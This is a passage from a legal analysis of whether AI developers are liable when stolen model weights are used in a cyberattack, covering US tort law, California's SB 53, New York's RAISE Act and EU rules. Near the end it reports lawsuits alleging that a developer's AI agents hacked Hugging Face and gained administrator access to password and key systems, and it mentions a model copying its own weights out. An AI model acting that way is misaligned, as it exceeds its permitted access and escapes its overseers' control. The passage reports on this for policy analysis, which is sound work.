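In the bulldozer case, the evidence of causation was that the same young men had failed to start a machine parked nearby that had the proper lock. Computer intruders are harder to predict, because one who finds a flaw patched may look for another. The owner in version A would need evidence that this thief would have failed or given up. That outcome is plausible for a criminal gang scanning for known flaws, but much less so for a state intelligence service with months to spare.

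The owner would also have to prove whose model the attacker used. Someone who runs a stolen copy on their own computers leaves no trace in the developer's logs, and fine-tuning may have changed how the model behaves. Unless investigators seize the attacker's machines or find a copy of the weights, the owner may know of the theft and the later attack but only suspect that they are connected. Even with proof, the developer could argue, as it could have under SB 1047, that a freely available model would have worked as well. These ordinary problems of evidence could defeat a claim even when the developer was obviously careless.

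### Two crimes in the chain

The Restatements of Torts are summaries of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and many courts follow. Under § 448 of the second Restatement, a deliberate crime that the defendant's carelessness made possible is normally a superseding cause, which relieves the defendant of liability. It does not if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that the carelessness might create an opportunity for such a crime and that someone might take it. Under § 449, a crime does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that crime was one of the hazards that made the defendant's conduct careless. Traynor applied an earlier version of this rule to the bulldozer case and held that the young men's deliberate misconduct was not a superseding cause.

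Under section 19 of the third Restatement, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably allows somebody else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless.

Under these rules, the theft itself is a weak defence for a developer with bad security, because developers secure weights to prevent theft. Whether the developer is also liable for an attack that uses the stolen weights depends on why it should have secured them. The weights are valuable property, so a developer might argue that it was careless only with its own property. Traynor accepted a similar distinction in the car case, reasoning that Mrs Stanley had been negligent towards her own property but not towards the motorcyclist. The argument would be weak if the developer had published a policy of guarding its weights to keep dangerous abilities from criminals.

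The closest precedent for a theft followed by criminal misuse is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). According to the employees' complaint, hackers stole the personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre, and criminals used them to file false tax returns. The court held that an employer must take reasonable care to protect sensitive data it keeps on internet-accessible computers, which it described as an existing duty applied to new facts. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Supreme Court of Pennsylvania Ruling on Common Law Duty* (2018) explains that the hackers' crime was not a superseding cause because the employer's alleged conduct had created the situation they exploited.

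*Dittman* helps the grid's owner, but there are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The employees had to hand over their details to keep their jobs, whereas the owner had no relationship with the developer. Stolen tax details have an obvious criminal use, but someone might steal a model just to run it cheaply or to catch up with a competitor. The court also decided only whether the case could proceed, so it assumed the employees' allegations were true. A California judge need not follow a Pennsylvania decision, and appeals courts in some other states had previously reasoned the other way (Washington Legal Foundation, 2019).

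The trial judge in *Dittman* had dismissed the claim for reasons that a developer would surely repeat. The judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits, saw no generally accepted standard for protecting data, and noted that a hacked company is a victim too. The worry about lawsuits is weak for frontier models, because few companies make them. The lack of a standard is a more serious objection, though expert witnesses could at least start from RAND's security levels.

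Explosives seem an even better comparison, because thieves may steal them in order to do damage. In 1973 four young men broke into a storage magazine outside Anchorage and blew up about 80,000 pounds of explosives, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The blast damaged buildings more than two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978), Justice Matthews held that the companies responsible for the magazine were strictly liable and rejected their argument that the thieves' crime was a superseding cause. He reasoned that it was not "highly extraordinary" for thieves to destroy a building to cover their tracks, and the companies knew of at least six earlier break-ins.

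But those explosives went off where the companies had stored them, and Matthews stressed that this was exactly the danger storing them had created. A stolen model is more like dynamite that thieves carry away and somebody else uses months later to destroy a bridge. *Yukon* did not decide a case like that, but its reasoning still helps the grid's owner, because Matthews refused to require that a defendant foresee the precise details of a crime.

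### How the two versions would come out

The owner has a respectable claim in version A. A court would probably find a duty, the unpatched flaw is strong evidence of carelessness, and the theft is the hazard the patch should have prevented. The attack on the grid is harder to decide, and depends on whether the developer knew, for example from its own tests, that the model could help with such attacks. If it did, a jury could reasonably treat the attack as one of the risks that made the failure to patch careless. A long delay, or a chain of several holders between the thief and the attacker, would weaken the claim.

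In version B, the claim should fail however large the damage, because a developer with strong security has probably not been careless. A court should therefore not need to consider the thief's crime.

Even a successful claim might not recover the full $800 million. The owner could claim for destroyed transformers, but a factory that lost a week's production in the blackout would have trouble recovering its losses. California's Supreme Court held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income when they had suffered no injury or property damage. In Pennsylvania, however, the court in *Dittman* allowed employees to claim purely financial losses because the duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. Much of the harm from a cyberattack is lost business, so California's rule could remove a large part of the developer's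 liability.

### The case for strict liability

Strict liability would make the developer pay in version B as well, because nobody would have to prove that it was careless. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues for strict liability on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe. A developer that only has to match known precautions has little reason to invent better ones, and it will be extremely difficult to prove that it should have done more if no one had thought of a better method. Weil responds to the worry that strict liability would discourage innovation by arguing that a model should still be profitable to build if it is worth more to society than the harm it causes.

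Weil was writing about an early draft of SB 1047 and did not discuss theft, but the argument partly applies there too. A developer may have no affordable way to keep out a foreign intelligence service, but it can still train a less dangerous model, remove hazardous material from the training data, or wait until its security improves. Negligence law rarely penalises a company for pursuing a lawful project, whereas strict liability would make the developer consider the cost of a theft before it starts training. This is the best reason to extend strict liability to version B.

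Strict liability is harder to fit into existing law. Weil relies on the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, which covers blasting and hazardous waste disposal. The third Restatement's test requires an uncommon activity that foreseeably puts people or property in serious danger even if everyone involved is careful. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but harm from stolen weights requires a thief and an attacker, neither of whom is exercising reasonable care. Unlike dynamite, which can explode even when everyone is careful, weights on a server can't damage a power grid until somebody runs them. A court could impose strict liability on other grounds, but a legislature would be more likely to do so.

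Strict liability also works badly when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. In the earlier example, suppose the harm is $100 billion and the developer is worth $5 billion. The extra security would save society an expected $150 million a year, but it would save the developer only $7.5 million, because bankruptcy caps its losses, so the developer would not spend the $30 million. Weil proposes compulsory insurance, along with punitive damages for lesser harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. Insurance seems the better remedy for theft. If the penalties extended to thefts discovered before anyone used the weights, a developer would have a strong reason to hide a theft just when a prompt warning would do the most good.

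Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would instead limit developers' tort liability. Ball does not dismiss such liability outright, but sees shortcomings in it as a way to govern AI during the transition to much more advanced systems. Under this proposal, developers could volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Those that met a heightened standard of care would gain protection from tort suits over misuse of their models. Specialists would set that standard in advance, so a jury would not judge these developers' care in hindsight.

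It is unclear whether that protection would cover stolen weights. Ball refers in one place to misuse by customers and in another to misuse by users, and a thief might count as a user but not as a customer. The proposal's examples of safeguards don't include protecting weights. They do include monitoring for illicit requests, but that is useless once a thief runs the model elsewhere. A developer should not gain immunity for thefts by meeting standards that don't cover theft. If the private bodies did set and check strict security requirements, the developer in version B would have a clear defence, while the developer in version A would have broken the rules it had to follow to be protected.

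## What the laws passed since SB 1047 require

California, New York and the EU have regulated frontier developers since SB 1047 failed, but none of their laws gives people harmed by a stolen model a clear way to get compensation. California and New York require large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, and the penalties are small. The EU requires adequate security and can impose much larger fines.

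Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He did not object to the duty to secure weights or to the Attorney General's power to sue over it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes him agreeing that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", though "bad actors" could mean thieves or careless developers. The law that followed the veto nevertheless largely dropped liability for poor security.

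### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Cal OES (2025), the state's emergency services office, lists the law as effective from 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of their cost. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The developer in the test case is assumed to be one of them.

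SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (§ 22757.12(a)(7)). SB 53 sets no standard for how strong those practices must be, whereas SB 1047 would have required reasonable protections.

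The outcome of version A therefore depends on what the developer promised. If it committed in its framework to installing urgent patches within two weeks, leaving a known flaw open for months was a violation. If it promised only "industry-standard security", the Attorney General would have a harder time proving a violation. The law has a serious weakness in that a vague framework is safer for the developer than a precise one.

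Some provisions limit vagueness. The developer must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. If it materially weakens its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. But it can redact passages to protect its cybersecurity, so the public may never see the promise it broke, though the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

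In version B, a developer that followed its framework has not violated any requirement, even if the framework openly excludes attacks by foreign intelligence services. That omission would have been hard to defend under SB 1047.

### A theft that has hurt nobody

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Theft of weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (§ 22757.11(d)(1)). A developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

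The $800 million attack on the grid falls short of that figure. Even $2 billion in damage might not be enough, because a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A model that an attacker directed step by step would not meet that condition. If the blackout killed a hospital patient, however, the developer would probably have to report the theft, because the theft would then have resulted in a death.

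By then a warning would be of little use. A faster rule in SB 53 requires disclosure within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a theft that has hurt nobody, because such a theft is not yet a critical safety incident. A developer could discover that a criminal gang had copied its best model and have no duty under SB 53 to tell anyone.

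The July 2025 draft would have made any unauthorised access to weights, or any theft of them, reportable. A second analysis, published in September by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the cuts legislators later made "to address opposition concerns". They limited the reporting of certain incidents to those that cause actual harm, and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Legislators could reasonably have excluded trivial incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, without also excluding the complete theft of a model.

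The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include a theft that damages property. This definition affects only which employees the chapter protects. It covers staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, who may go to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe their employer has violated the act. In version A, the state could learn about the unpatched flaw from an engineer whose warnings led to no action.

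### Capped penalties instead of damages

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. In September 2025, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a court might treat a flaw left unfixed for six months as one violation or as several. A developer with less than $500 million of revenue must still report incidents but faces no penalty under the act for failing to do so.

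In version A, a single violation would cost the developer at most $1 million, or 0.5 per cent of what it spent on computing power. Under SB 1047, the same lapse could have cost it up to $20 million, plus damages. A $1 million penalty probably wouldn't change the security budget of a company this size, though the embarrassment of a public lawsuit might.

SB 53 gives the owner of the grid no new claim, but it preserves remedies under existing law, so the owner could still sue for negligence. The act might even help the owner prove it. A developer's promise of prompt patching in its framework is good evidence that it considered such patching necessary, and the legislature found that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". California's Evidence Code also lets a court presume negligence when a defendant violated a statute designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The developer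 would argue that SB 53 is designed to prevent catastrophes above $1 billion, and that this attack was not one.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so the owner would have to seek the developer's report in its own lawsuit.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It would have required large developers to adopt a protocol with reasonable cybersecurity protections, including against sophisticated attackers. They would also have had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

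Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, who passed them in 2026. The amended law closely follows SB 53. It requires developers to publish a framework, and it has the same revenue threshold and much the same definition of a critical safety incident. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which helps little if the theft itself isn't reportable. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The state Attorney General enforces the act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers.

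The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can't yet apply to either version of the test case. After that date, the results should be close to California's. The developer in version A would owe up to $1 million if it had broken its own framework, and the developer in version B would probably owe nothing.

### Whether federal law has displaced the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws but rejected it in July, as the California Attorney General noted. In September the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry in which it suggested it might override state AI laws through its own regulations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025) describes a letter of objection from 24 state attorneys general. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice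 Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have preempted either act. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Cal OES may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of SB 53's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### The EU's duty of adequate security

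The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate", but its recitals mention accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left the cybersecurity duty in place.

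The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but following the code is the easiest way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories set a "security goal" specifying which attackers their defences should stop, including at least outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. That is roughly RAND's level 3, unless the company expects states to attack. An appendix lists basic measures such as software updates, encryption of the weights, and a record of every device that stores them.

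Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days, even if nobody has been injured. The code covers a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, a possibility that SB 53's reference to "internal or external parties" doesn't clearly include.

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which has been able to impose fines since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or recall it, although a recall does not affect stolen copies. Fines, which do not go to victims, can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion of turnover, the maximum is €150 million.

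It is unclear whether the Act covers the test case, because the thief copied the weights before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market. But the recitals call for security throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission's guidelines treat as starting with the main training run. A developer preparing a European launch would be unwise to rely on the exclusion, though one that had never intended to sell the model in Europe would have a much better argument for it.

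If Article 55 applies, the developer in version A appears to have breached it, since security that leaves a known flaw unpatched is hard to call adequate. A provider can be fined only if it also acted intentionally or negligently, so the developer in version B should avoid a fine as long as its defences suited the attackers it had reason to expect.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act |
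|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must secure | Covered models and derivatives in its control | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights | Systemic-risk models and their infrastructure |
| Standard | Reasonable protections, including against sophisticated attackers | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | "Adequate" protection |
| When it must report a theft | Within 72 hours, if the theft increased the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, if the theft led to death, injury or catastrophe | Within 72 hours, if it led to similar harm | Within 5 days, under the Code of Practice |
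| Who enforces | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | State Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Damages | Attorney General could seek them | None under the act | None under the act | None under the Act |

### The new Product Liability Directive

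The EU's new Product Liability Directive entitles victims to compensation without requiring them to prove carelessness. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the harm.

Stolen, unreleased weights will probably fall outside the directive. Under Article 11, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that they did not place the product on the market or put it into service. The previous directive had a similar defence, and in *Veedfald* (2001) the EU's Court of Justice explained that it mainly covers products that somebody other than the producer has taken out of the production process, as a thief does by copying weights from a server.

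The defence is less secure for a leak. Supplying a product for free can still count as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of business. A developer that sent its weights to hundreds of European researchers, as Meta did worldwide with LLaMA, could struggle to show that it had never supplied the product. A developer that had already used the model commercially in the EU might also have put it into service.

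The directive's rule on third parties may not help the victim in version A. Article 13 prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability because a third party's act contributed to the harm, and the recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in the product. But the weakness in version A was in the developer's server. The model may have worked as its makers intended, in which case the victim has no defect to complain about.

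The company that owns the grid could not claim for its lost transformers in any event, because only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family whose freezer failed in the power surge could in principle sue. Liability under the directive doesn't depend on fault, so the result is the same in versions A and B.

The Commission had proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. A company suing over stolen weights in Europe must therefore rely on national tort law, which varies by member state.

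### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

Lawyers are using older laws against AI developers in two California lawsuits, though both concern OpenAI's own agents, not stolen weights. Hugging Face, the direct victim of the July 2026 attack, had demanded $100 million but had not sued when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed the first suit on 29 September. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. LASST alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaching the state's computer crime statute. It wants an injunction, not damages, and had to show that it was itself injured. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues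 OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites dozens of hours that its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The hacking claim would not work against a developer whose weights were stolen, because it requires the defendant to have knowingly accessed someone's computers without permission or caused such access. The developer in the test case is itself the victim of an intrusion. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which took effect in January 2026 and could matter more. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the stolen model attacked the grid with little human direction, the developer could not blame the model. It could still blame the thief, because the section allows arguments about causation and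 foreseeability.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers dangers to the community at large. Its caption does not cite SB 53, perhaps partly because that law defines its terms narrowly and counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards.

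*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the remedies sought as an injunction, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta's theories would apply to stolen weights better than LASST's hacking claim would. A developer that advertised strong security while leaving a known flaw unpatched could face a claim for misleading the public, even if nobody had yet misused the weights. The nuisance claim would be harder to apply, because OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whereas a developer in version A only made it easier for criminals to act. If Bonta wins, a future Attorney General could argue that storing dangerous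 weights carelessly also endangers the public, and a court could order the developer to protect its remaining models. The grid's owner would still have to bring its own claim for damages.

The complaint also states that OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to critical company systems. Stanciuc reports that these included the system that stores passwords and keys. Nothing indicates that the agents copied any weights, but a developer could no longer plausibly argue that an intrusion by its own models was unforeseeable.

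### Proposals in the Senate

On 30 September 2026 several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse it. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes their aim as giving companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents and other harms. Theft was not the stated concern. A law that held makers responsible for every misuse of their models would make the developer in version B pay despite its strong security, while one limited to misuse by customers would cover neither version.

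Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced an earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would let victims sue developers over AI systems that were defectively designed or lacked adequate warnings. Under that wording, someone harmed by a stolen model would face the same problem as under the EU directive, because an unpatched server is not a defect in the model's design. The victim might argue instead that a model is defectively designed if a thief can remove its safeguards in minutes. That argument would apply to version B as well as version A, and to almost every model now on the market.
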